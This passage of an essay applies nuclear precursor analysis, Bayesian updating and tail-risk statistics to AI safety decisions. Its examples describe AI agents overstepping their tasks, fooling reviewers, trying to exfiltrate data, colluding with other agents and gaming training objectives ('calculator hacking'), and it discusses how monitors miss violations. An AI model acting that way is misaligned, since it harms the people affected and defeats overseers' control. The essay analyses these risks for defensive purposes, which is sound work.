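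Analysts score an equipment fault differently if nothing happened that required the equipment. They calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. If the plant loses grid power once in 20 years on average, and one generator was broken for 30 days, the chance of losing power in those days was about 0.4%. The probability of core damage after a power loss is 0.01 with the generator broken and 0.0005 with it working. Multiplying the difference by 0.4% gives an increase of about 0.00004.

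NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets the cut-offs:

| Class | Conditional probability of core damage, or increase in it |
|---|---|
| Precursor | At least 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Important precursor | At least 1 in 10,000 |
| Significant precursor | At least 1 in 1,000 |

The agency reports significant precursors to Congress. The lowest cut-off, which decides whether an event counts as a precursor at all, can be higher for events such as a reactor shutdown, depending on the plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire that shut down the Waterford plant scored 6 in a million. It did not count as a precursor because Waterford's own cut-off was 18 in a million.

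The most recent significant precursor in the NRC's list dates from 2002, when staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered cracked nozzles and damage to the lid of the reactor vessel. If the lid had given way, cooling water would have escaped and emergency pumps would have had to replace it, eventually by recirculating water from a sump. But debris could have blocked the sump, and a design fault could have disabled the pumps. No accident happened. Analysts scored the combination of faults at 0.006, meaning that it raised the probability of core damage by 0.6 percentage points, and finished their analysis in March 2005. Reyes (2005), in *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, attributes the "significant" classification to the faults existing at the same time. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks,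 scored 0.4.

### How the totals compare with plant risk models

Analysts estimate the industry's rate of core damage by adding up the scores and dividing by the number of reactor-years. Sattison reports an estimate of 2.3 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years from the 169 precursors of 1969 to 1979, and 0.16 per 1,000 from the 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981. The second period had more precursors per calendar year, but its estimated risk was about 14 times lower. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. He warns against reading longer trends from the reports, because the agency later changed its models and selection rules many times.

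Reyes found that the average for 1993 to 2004 agreed, to within an order of magnitude, with the frequencies that plant risk models predicted. This agreement is weaker support for the models than it appears, because the NRC also used plant models to calculate the precursor scores. If those models made backup generators look ten times too reliable, both the prediction and the scores could be too low. The independent evidence in the record is how often the initial failures happen and what kind they are.

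The match was weaker for types of failure. About 26% of the precursors from 1993 to 2004 began with an event, or involved a type of failure, that the plant's own risk model did not explicitly include.

Reyes also warns that adding scores can double-count risk. Suppose an accident requires the grid to fail while the generator is out of action. The grid fails once a year, and the generator is out of action for 1% of the year, so the true rate is 0.01 accidents a year. An analyst who scores the grid failure gets 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. An analyst who scores the generator's 3.65 days out of action also gets 0.01, the chance that the grid fails in those days. Adding the two gives 0.02, twice the true rate. An AI company would make the same mistake if it added the scores for every agent that reached forbidden credentials to the scores for every hour that its monitor was down.

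Other errors make the total too low. It leaves out events below the cut-off and accident types that the models do not cover. Most of the NRC's plant models still exclude fires and floods that start inside the plant, although the agency has added earthquakes and high winds. In 1990, analysts identified 28 precursors but could not score another 53 potentially significant events, because analysing them was impractical or there was too little information. Because of such problems, the agency has mainly used the totals to follow changes over time.

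A few events can also make up most of the total risk. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, calculates that two of them account for about 65% of the combined risk. Misjudging either of those two would matter more than misjudging most of the other 72.

### Three near-misses in a year

An AI developer could score its near-misses in the same way. Here is an example with invented figures, in which a serious event means a large loss to people outside the company:

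| Near-miss | Chance that the remaining barriers would fail |
|---|---|
| An agent finds credentials outside its task, and a monitor ends the session | 1% |
| An agent submits malicious code to a public project, and a reviewer rejects it | 5% |
| An agent tries to send data to an outside server, and the network blocks it | 0.1% |

The sum is 0.061 serious events a year, or about one every 16 years if the company keeps running similar agents under similar conditions. The company has had no serious events, so from a direct count it could only have concluded that the rate is probably below three a year.

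The 0.061 is still very uncertain. One near-miss, the malicious code, accounts for 82% of it, so the estimate would have been 0.011 if that near-miss had not happened and 0.111 if it had happened twice. Its 5% score is also a judgement. An analyst might reach 5% by assuming that a reviewer would approve such code 20% of the time, and that approved code would cause serious damage 25% of the time before anyone removed it. If reviewers actually approve it half the time, the score rises to 12.5% and the total to 0.136. If they approve it only 4% of the time, the total falls to 0.021.

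The record contains one rejection, which is compatible with all these figures. An estimate based on near-misses therefore also depends on the analyst's model of what would have happened next.

That view has to allow for links between the barriers, so the 25% should be the chance of serious damage given that the agent has already fooled a reviewer. An agent that can fool a reviewer, perhaps by inventing supporters for its code as the agent in the British test did, may also be better than average at hiding what the code does. Touzet and colleagues note that published attempts to quantify risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

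Nuclear analysts can estimate many of their probabilities from past tests of pumps, valves and generators. An AI company can test its monitor in a similar way by planting violations and counting how many it misses. If the monitor catches 60 out of 60, then by the rule of three its failure rate could still be up to 5%. Supporting the 1% in the table would take about 300 tests without a miss. Barriers outside the company, such as the attention of a volunteer who maintains public software, are much harder to test.

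### Combining the record with the modelled rate

Often an analyst already has a rate from a risk model and wants to know how far a new event should change it. Bayesian updating, which combines an earlier estimate with new data, gives an answer if the analyst can say how much evidence the earlier estimate is worth. For a rate, the analyst can treat the model as if it were a record of w years:

updated rate = (r × w + k) / (w + t)

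Here r is the modelled rate, and k is the number of events observed in t years. The formula is exact if events happen independently at a constant rate and the uncertainty about that rate follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative.

If the modelled rate is 0.01 serious events a year, giving the model a weight of 50 years means counting it as half an event in 50 years of observation. If one event happens in the next year, the updated rate is 1.5/51, or about 0.029. With a weight of 500 years, the model counts as five events in 500 years, and the same event raises the rate only to 6/501, or about 0.012.

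| Weight of the model | Implied 90% range for the rate | After one event in a year | After a year with no event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 0.00004 to 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.0098 |
| 500 years | 0.004 to 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.00998 |

A year without an event changes the estimate very little, because a quiet year is what the model led everyone to expect.

One way to choose the weight is to use the second column of the table. An analyst who chooses 500 years is claiming that the top of the range for the rate is only about five times the bottom. If the experts behind the modelled rate disagree by a factor of 100 or more, a weight of 500 years is far too high, and even 50 may be generous, however much work went into the model.

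A record of past predictions would be better evidence of how much weight a model deserves. If a company's earlier models predicted the number of near-misses in each quarter and were usually wrong by a factor of three, its next model deserves little weight. The company should also choose the weight before it sees the new events. Otherwise it can outweigh almost any bad result by deciding afterwards that the model was worth 500 years of data.

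### How the weight can decide a release

The weight matters in the opening example. The analysts had assumed two near-misses in six months, but the log contained eleven. At the assumed rate, the chance of a billion-dollar loss was 0.4% a year, below the 1% limit for the release.

If the assumed rate counts as much as six months of observation, the updated rate is (2 + 11)/2 = 6.5 near-misses per six months. The chance of the loss rises in proportion, to 1.3%, and the release fails. If the assumed rate counts as much as two and a half years of observation, the updated rate is (10 + 11)/6 = 3.5, the chance is 0.7%, and the release passes. At a weight of exactly one year, the chance equals the 1% limit. A regulator could therefore ask the developer to justify giving the assumed rate at least a year's weight, which is a narrower question than whether the model is right.

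The log suggests that the analysts' knowledge wasn't worth two and a half years of data. If it had been, they should have expected to see eleven or more near-misses only about once in 10,000 such periods. The formula would average the two sources even if they conflicted, so an analyst should check for conflict before applying it. When the conflict is this large, it makes sense to find out why the assumption was wrong and to rely mostly on the log until then.

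The log also shows that the safeguards worked eleven times out of eleven. An analyst can update the safeguards' failure rate with the same arithmetic, using trials instead of years. Suppose the risk model gave them a 10% chance of failing, and the analyst treats that figure as one failure in ten trials. Adding the eleven successes lowers the failure rate to 1/21, or 4.8%. With the rate of 6.5 near-misses, the chance of the loss is then about 0.6%, and the release now passes. If the analyst instead treats the 10% as ten failures in a hundred trials, the failure rate falls only to 9%, the chance of the loss is about 1.2%, and the release fails.

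An estimate should use both halves of the log, but they are not equally reliable. The eleven near-misses definitely happened. The eleven successes show how the safeguards perform against an agent that may not have been trying to get past them, and a more capable or more persistent agent could defeat them much more often. A single fault in the monitor could also let through a series of violations, so the successes may not be eleven independent trials. Both are reasons to change the failure rate less than the arithmetic suggests.

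### Events that the model did not contain

Updating does not help with an event that analysts left out of the model, because the omission gives the event a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. They have to change the model first. The NRC's analysts routinely do this when a plant's model cannot represent what happened. In the programme's first years, the standard models covered only four kinds of initial event, and analysts built new models for cases that did not fit.

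An unfamiliar event may not fit the nearest existing scenario. In the British test, an agent offered to collaborate with others and left them accounts to use. This event needs its own scenario, with its own remaining barriers, rather than being recorded as another case of an agent exceeding its task. A safeguard that examines each run separately might stop a lone agent and still miss several agents that build on one another's work. The new scenario needs a low weight because nobody has had time to study the event.

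Analysts can also set aside some risk in advance for events they have not thought of, using the nuclear record as a rough starting point. If 26% of precursors fall outside the model, the modelled part is 74% of the total, so dividing the estimate by 0.74 raises it by about a third. This assumes that unmodelled precursors are as dangerous on average as the others, which the percentage does not show. The unmodelled share is probably larger for AI. Nuclear engineers had been studying the same basic reactor designs for decades, whereas AISI, which specialises in testing AI agents, did not anticipate that the agents would use their internet access to target real people.

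A near-miss that fits no scenario in the model is also evidence about the rest of the model. If a third of this year's near-misses fit no scenario, the experts' ranges for the existing scenarios are probably too narrow as well. Touzet and colleagues recommend continually updating AI risk models with incidents and the results of adversarial tests. These updates should change the list of scenarios as well as their numbers.

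### Do small events predict large ones?

A much simpler method would be to multiply the number of near-misses by a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in 1931. He claimed that for every workplace accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers have often taken this to mean that they can predict and prevent serious accidents by concentrating on frequent small ones.

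Using the ratio means giving every near-miss the same score of 1 in 300. The scores of nuclear precursors range from one in a million to 0.4, so that single score would be more than 100 times too low for the most serious and more than 3,000 times too high for the least serious. For the developer in the opening example, the ratio gives 11/300, or about 0.04 major events in six months, whether the developer's safeguards are excellent or broken.

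The nuclear record also allows a rough test of whether small precursors keep pace with large ones. Sattison lists the number in each band of scores by year. From 1988 to 1992 the NRC used broadly the same models and selection rules:

| Year | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 11 | 14 | 7 |
| 1989 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| 1990 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
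| 1991 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 1992 | 13 | 7 | 7 |

The year with the fewest precursors in the lowest band had the most in the highest. The table also shows nothing like the steep pyramid Heinrich described, though this is partly because the agency discards so many trivial reports before scoring. Five years is a short series, and 1991 may have been a fluke.

Over the longer period from 1993 to 2004, Reyes found a statistically significant rise in the lowest of the three bands and a statistically significant fall in the highest. He attributes the rise to a regional blackout in 2003 and to the agency analysing more kinds of events, so it does not show that plants became worse at avoiding small problems. But the larger precursors became rarer without a matching fall in the smaller ones, so the ratio between them was not fixed.

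This evidence is indirect, because it compares near-misses of different seriousness, and none of them ended in core damage. It is enough to reject a universal ratio, but not the weaker claim that some small events help predict large ones, which holds when the small events are early steps on the same path. A developer that halves the number of factual errors in its chatbot's answers has no reason to expect fewer thefts of the model's parameters. But where every path to a billion-dollar loss starts with an agent reaching credentials outside its task, halving the number of times this happens halves the chance of that loss, provided that the near-misses prevented are as dangerous as the ones that remain.

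## Allowing for rare extreme events

A record of near-misses can give a rough idea of how often to expect a billion-dollar loss, but it contains little evidence about how much larger a loss could be. Suppose one technology has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. Both have an expected harm of $10 million a year, so a limit on expected harm would treat them as equally safe, even though insurers could pay for the first loss and probably nobody could pay for the second.

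The developer in the opening example caps the annual chance of losing $1 billion or more at 1%. The first technology only just meets this limit, while the second meets it easily because its chance of such a loss is a thousand times smaller.

### Exceedance curves and limit lines

A regulator can avoid this problem by limiting the probability of every size of loss. An exceedance curve shows, for each amount, the chance of losing that much or more in a year. To draw one from a simulation, an analyst counts the share of simulated years with a loss at or above each amount. A frequency–severity limit line is the highest curve that the regulator will accept. One common form is

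P(loss ≥ S in a year) ≤ 1% × ($1 billion / S)ᵏ

where k determines how quickly the permitted probability falls as losses grow. On a chart with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line that slopes down more steeply when k is larger.

With k = 1, the limit for a $1 trillion loss is 1 in 100,000, so both technologies are exactly at their limits. With k = 2, the limit falls to 1 in 100 million, and the second technology's risk is 1,000 times too high. Dutch guidelines for hazardous plants use k = 2 and count deaths instead of dollars. They allow a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill ten or more people, and 1 in 10 million for those that kill a hundred or more.

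A value of k above one suits a society that fears large disasters more than the same harm spread over many small ones. One reason is that a large disaster can overwhelm the hospitals, insurers and governments that would help after a small one.

In the opening example, the simulated losses were $100 million in 260 of the 10,000 years and $5 billion in 40:

| Loss in a year | Simulated chance | Limit with k = 1 | Limit with k = 2 |
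|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million or more | 3% | 10% | 100% |
| $1 billion or more | 0.4% | 1% | 1% |
| $5 billion or more | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.04% |

The release passed the developer's original limit, which applied only at $1 billion, but it fails on both lines. The chance of losing $5 billion is 0.4%, the same as the chance of losing $1 billion.

A limit line is useful only if analysts can estimate the far end of the curve, where losses are rare and extreme. In the Monte Carlo simulation, no year cost more than $5 billion, but only because the analysts had assumed every serious loss was the same size. Running it more times would not produce a larger loss.

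### Power-law tails

Many kinds of loss, including deaths in terrorist attacks, roughly follow a power law above some size. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in the loss divides its probability by the same factor:

P(loss ≥ S) = P(loss ≥ S₀) × (S₀ / S)ᵅ

The number α is the tail exponent, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If the yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is 1%, the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion is 1 in 10,000 when α is 1, and 1 in a million when α is 2. With a thin tail, a loss that large would be practically impossible. For example, if losses above $1 billion followed an exponential distribution and exceeded $1 billion by an average of $1 billion, the yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵.

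A technology can be well within the limit for a $1 billion loss and still exceed the limit for larger losses. Suppose its chance of a $1 billion loss is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, and its tail exponent is 1.5. If k is 2, the permitted probability falls faster than the actual one as losses grow. The two are equal at $100 billion, and the actual probability exceeds the limit for any larger loss.

A short record can't give a precise estimate of a power law's exponent, because the standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of events. With 20 events and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% range runs from about 0.84 to 2.16. If the chance of a $1 billion loss is 1%, the chance of a $100 billion loss is then between 1 in 4,800 and 1 in 2.1 million. This calculation also assumes that a power law is the right model.

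When the exponent is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution doesn't exist. The average of a longer and longer record keeps growing, because ever larger losses arrive often enough to pull it up. Real losses do have a maximum, since nobody can lose more than the world contains, but the expected harm then depends on the maximum that the analyst assumes. The next table shows the expected yearly harm from losses above $1 billion when their yearly chance is 1%:

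| Tail exponent | If no loss can exceed $1 trillion | If no loss can exceed $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 million | $20 million |
| 1 | $79 million | $125 million |
| 0.5 | $622 million | $6.3 billion |

The assumed maximum barely affects the expected harm when the exponent is 2, but when the exponent is 0.5, raising the maximum a hundredfold makes the expected harm ten times larger, even with the same recorded events. A developer could then meet a limit on expected harm just by assuming a lower maximum.

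### Terrorist attacks and pandemics

Terrorism has a much longer record of deadly events than AI, and even that record leaves the probability of the largest attacks uncertain. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate how likely an attack as large as that of 11 September 2001 had been. They removed that attack from the data and resampled the rest 10,000 times. For each sample, they fitted a tail distribution to the attacks with at least ten deaths and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, the toll their database gave for New York. The largest attack left in the data had killed about 500 people.

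They repeated this with three shapes of tail, and used the same shapes to forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021 for different numbers of deadly attacks a year:

| Tail model | Chance, 1968–2007 | 90% range | Forecast with 400 attacks a year | With 2,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 20–41% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
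| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When Clauset and Woodard also let the starting point of the power law vary, the historical estimate rose to 35%, with a range from 18% to 67%. All of these figures contradict the view that the attack was a freak event. But statistical tests could not identify the best-fitting shape, even with data on thousands of attacks. The forecasts depended more on the number of attacks a year than on the shape, so counting ordinary events is still useful when the tail is unclear.

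Their exponent for all attacks was 1.4 in the form used above, so the distribution has a heavy tail but still has a mean. (They report 2.4 because they give the exponent of the probability density.) For attacks in which the attacker and target came from different countries, the exponent was 0.93, which is too low for the distribution to have a mean.

Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that some statisticians questioned how best to model extremes and whether attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) raises a problem with predicting rare events from past history alone. The record supports that concern, since the yearly number of deadly attacks rose about twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard accept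 that the process probably changes over the long term, and note that their estimates include the effect of past efforts to prevent attacks. If those efforts weakened, the estimates would be too low.

Pandemics may have an even heavier tail. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb analysed 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years that each killed at least 1,000 people. They concluded that the tail was so heavy that there would be no finite mean if deaths had no upper limit. Since an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, they capped deaths at the world's population and derived a finite mean. In their view, policymakers should prepare for the extremes and give little weight to an average of past epidemics.

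Corral (2021), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that a power law was possible but not established. Data simulated from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, looked just like the real record. Death tolls for ancient plagues are also rough guesses, and medicine and travel have changed since. The criticism weakens the claim about the mean more than the practical warning, because a log-normal distribution wide enough to match these data also makes enormous epidemics far more likely than a thin-tailed distribution would.

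AI has no comparable record of large losses that could be used to estimate an exponent. An analyst can use a range of exponents from related harms, such as cyberattacks or epidemics, and check whether the decision changes across that range. If a release passes with an exponent of 2 and fails with an exponent of 1, the available data can't justify passing it.

### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

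Very small probabilities create a different problem, because a mistake in the analysis may be far more likely than the catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write X for the catastrophe and A for the event that the argument in a risk report is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

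P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total chance of catastrophe is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

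The result depends almost entirely on the two numbers the reader supplied. Ord and colleagues argue that the 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1–1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They suggest looking separately for errors in the theory, in the model built from it and in the calculations. Arithmetic is unreliable even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill and about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. A sample of papers from two leading journals had errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results.

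There is much less evidence for the value of P(X | not A). If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the flawed-argument term would add one in a billion, and the report's figure would only double. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is unsupported than for replacing it.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty could lower a moderate probability estimate as well as raise it, but a one-in-a-billion estimate has almost no room to fall. They add that although no argument is ever certain, a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each of two arguments has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the flawed-argument term in the example drops back to one in a billion. Two arguments that share a theory or a data set would reduce the doubt much less.

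The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, prompted some of this work because critics feared it might create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number, so a court would learn more from examining how the argument could fail than from the number itself.

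For AI, errors in the analysis matter even at ordinary probabilities, because the risk models are so new. The developer's simulated chance of a billion-dollar loss was 0.4%. If there is a 10% chance that its risk model is badly wrong, and the chance of the loss would then be 5%, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.86%, just under the 1% limit. If the chance of a bad model is 20%, the total is 1.32% and the release exceeds the limit.

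### Records kept by survivors

A historical record can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Survivorship bias can also hide less extreme events. If an analyst collects logs only from AI companies that still exist, the worst accidents may be missing because they bankrupted the companies involved. The analyst can correct for this by tracing the companies that closed, but no similar correction is possible for extinction.

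Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), argue that people underestimate the risk of extinction because anyone who examines the record will find that humanity has survived, whatever the true risk was. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that the risk was low. Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), argues that there is no such bias to correct.

The disagreement over whether survival is evidence about risk can change an estimate considerably. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology has existed for 200 years and that its yearly risk of ending humanity is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Humanity had about a 13% chance of surviving that long at the higher risk and a 98% chance at the lower. Ordinary Bayesian updating reduces the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 12%, and the average estimate from about 0.5% a year to 0.13%. Someone who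 thinks survival is not evidence would keep the estimate at 0.5%.

The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad supports ordinary updating. A prisoner who survives fifty marksmen could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, because his survival was much more likely if they did. By the same reasoning, the fact that people are alive to read the record is some evidence that the risk is lower. Even on this more optimistic view, a short record isn't reassuring, because 200 years without extinction rules out only yearly risks above about 1.5%.

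Some evidence is unaffected by this dispute. Craters on the Moon show how often large asteroids arrive, whether or not anyone on Earth survived the impacts here. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a test in which the testers would survive a failure and could record it.

### Rare behaviour when many people use a model

Developers can observe one kind of extreme AI event directly. People send a popular model so many queries that even a one-in-a-million answer can appear every day, although a test of 1,000 answers would almost certainly miss it.

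Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such behaviour from a small test. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has what they call an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each query in the test set.
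2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. Extend the line to estimate scores too rare for the test set to contain.

The third step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. A test of 1,000 queries can reveal only the worst query in 1,000, but extending the line gives an estimate for the worst in 100,000.

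They tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for such requests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. Their method also forecast fairly accurately how often models chose power-seeking answers in multiple-choice questions.

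A factor of ten is a large error if the estimate is close to a limit. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because measuring the probability of any useful instructions would have taken much more computation. The largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many queries as the test, which is still far fewer than a popular product receives. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when an attempt fails.

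In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put 313 harmful requests to five models, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once with its most likely wording. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The safety ranking of some models also changed as the number of attempts grew.

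Generating 10,000 answers per request is expensive, so they also used importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then reduced the weight of each harmful answer in proportion to how much more likely the alteration had made it. If the altered model produces an answer fifty times as often as the original, the answer counts as one-fiftieth. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But harmless-looking changes to the wording of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to what people who word the request differently will receive.

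Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model's behaviour exceeds an extreme threshold, without access to the model's internal workings. They start from random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts and repeat. If one prompt in ten passes the cut-off at each of three successive stages, the probability of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. In some cases, as few as 200 evaluations were enough to make an estimate. The behaviours studied were excessively long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but are rarely dangerous. The probabilities apply only to artificially generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

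OpenAI has tried to make its pre-release tests more like actual use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

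The study also set a threshold of about 0.003% for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour. A behaviour just below this threshold could still appear nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies. Williams and colleagues say developers still need traditional stress tests for such tail risks, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the simulation as a complement to these tests.

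All four methods estimate how often a model produces a given output. To build an exceedance curve for harm, an analyst also has to estimate how much damage each output could do. If that damage has a power-law tail, the chance of a catastrophe remains uncertain even when the count of harmful answers is accurate.

### Testing a worst case on purpose

A developer that releases a model's parameters for download can't observe or stop later misuse, so forecasts based on ordinary conversations are of little help. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. They trained one version on biological threat tasks with access to a web browser, and another on hacking competitions.

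OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that altered versions of gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the High tier for biology and cybersecurity. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to biological capabilities but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

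This approach avoids estimating how many people will attempt an attack. If even a determined attacker with OpenAI's resources can't reach the capability threshold, the number of less capable attackers matters much less. But the worst case the team found is a lower bound on the true worst case. Attackers may later have better training methods, and they can combine the model with tools that did not exist in 2025.

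As an outside reviewer, METR (2025) assessed whether the fine-tuning could show that the model might reach High. It did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether releasing it was a good idea.

### Average, percentile and worst-case rules

Whoever sets a threshold has to choose which part of the distribution it applies to. The two technologies from the start of this section come out differently under each rule:

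| Rule | 1-in-100 chance of $1 billion | 1-in-100,000 chance of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $1 billion | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 1% of years | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Worst case | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| Limit line with k = 2 | At the limit | 1,000 times over |

The best argument for using expected harm is that it determines total losses in the long run, so a society that can absorb each loss has good reason to minimise it. The argument fails for a loss that nobody can absorb, because there is then no long run in which good years can offset it. It also fails in practice when the estimated average depends mainly on an assumed maximum loss.

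Percentile rules, also called 1-in-X rules, limit the loss at a chosen level of rarity. They are easy to explain and don't require an estimate of the largest possible loss. But they leave out every loss beyond the percentile, so the trillion-dollar loss in the table counts as zero. Brinley Codd and Gimber, in *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability*, add that people trust such figures too much. Their example is the 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the United States in the 31 years to August 2001, for which the 95th percentile was three deaths. Including September 2001 raises it to 13, still far below the nearly 3,000 deaths on 11 September.

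Trusting a low estimate of a rare event's probability can make the event more likely. In the 1980s, many investors bought "portfolio insurance", which limited their losses by selling automatically when prices fell. Its sellers relied on a pricing model that made an extreme crash look almost impossible. When the American stock market fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987, the automatic selling made the fall worse.

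Brinley Codd and Gimber suggest using expected shortfall, the average loss beyond the percentile, as a partial remedy. In the developer's simulation, the 99th-percentile loss is $100 million, but the average over the worst 1% of years is about $2.1 billion. If the worst losses were $500 billion instead of $5 billion, the percentile would stay the same and the average would rise to about $200 billion. But expected shortfall doesn't separate the two technologies in the table, because it is still an average and a smaller probability can offset a larger loss. It also doesn't exist when the tail exponent is 1 or less.

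A worst-case rule requires someone to say what the worst case is. Regulators often use the worst event on record. Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries (2018) show in *Challenges in Implementing Worst-Case Analysis* that this is an unreliable estimate even of the loss to expect once in a period as long as the record. With a tail exponent of 2, the worst recorded loss is 77% too high on average, because a few enormous events pull up the average, but it is too low in about 37% of records. They recommend fitting a curve to the tail when it is very heavy, since that uses more of the data. Neither method gives the worst loss that could ever happen.

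Critics also object that a worst-case rule could forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a path to disaster. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a person demands action by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this problem has little relevance to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That argument works for risks that many informed people put at 1% or more, but it doesn't help with a specific scenario put at one in a billion, where the error in the estimate could be larger than the estimate.

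Limit lines have the same weakness. With k = 2, the permitted probability of a $100 trillion loss is one in a trillion, and no developer could show that its model meets that limit. A regulator using such a line therefore has to end it at some maximum loss, or at some minimum probability below which it does not require proof.

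## Deciding whether to leave out the worst cases

A limit line has to end somewhere, so the regulator who draws it leaves out some losses as too large or too improbable to examine. Analysts make similar choices when they drop an event from a record, cap the damage in a simulation or treat a category of harm as someone else's responsibility. Any of these choices can determine whether an AI system is released. Suppose the developer in the opening example had capped losses at $900 million because it knew of no AI accident that had cost more. Its simulated chance of a billion-dollar loss would have fallen from 0.4% to zero, and recording more near-misses could not have raised it.

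### Stated and inferred reasons

Institutions that leave out an extreme case usually give one of five reasons:

| Stated reason | When it is sound | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has fixed the cause | The same fault cannot occur anywhere else | The fault exists in other places, or a similar one appears |
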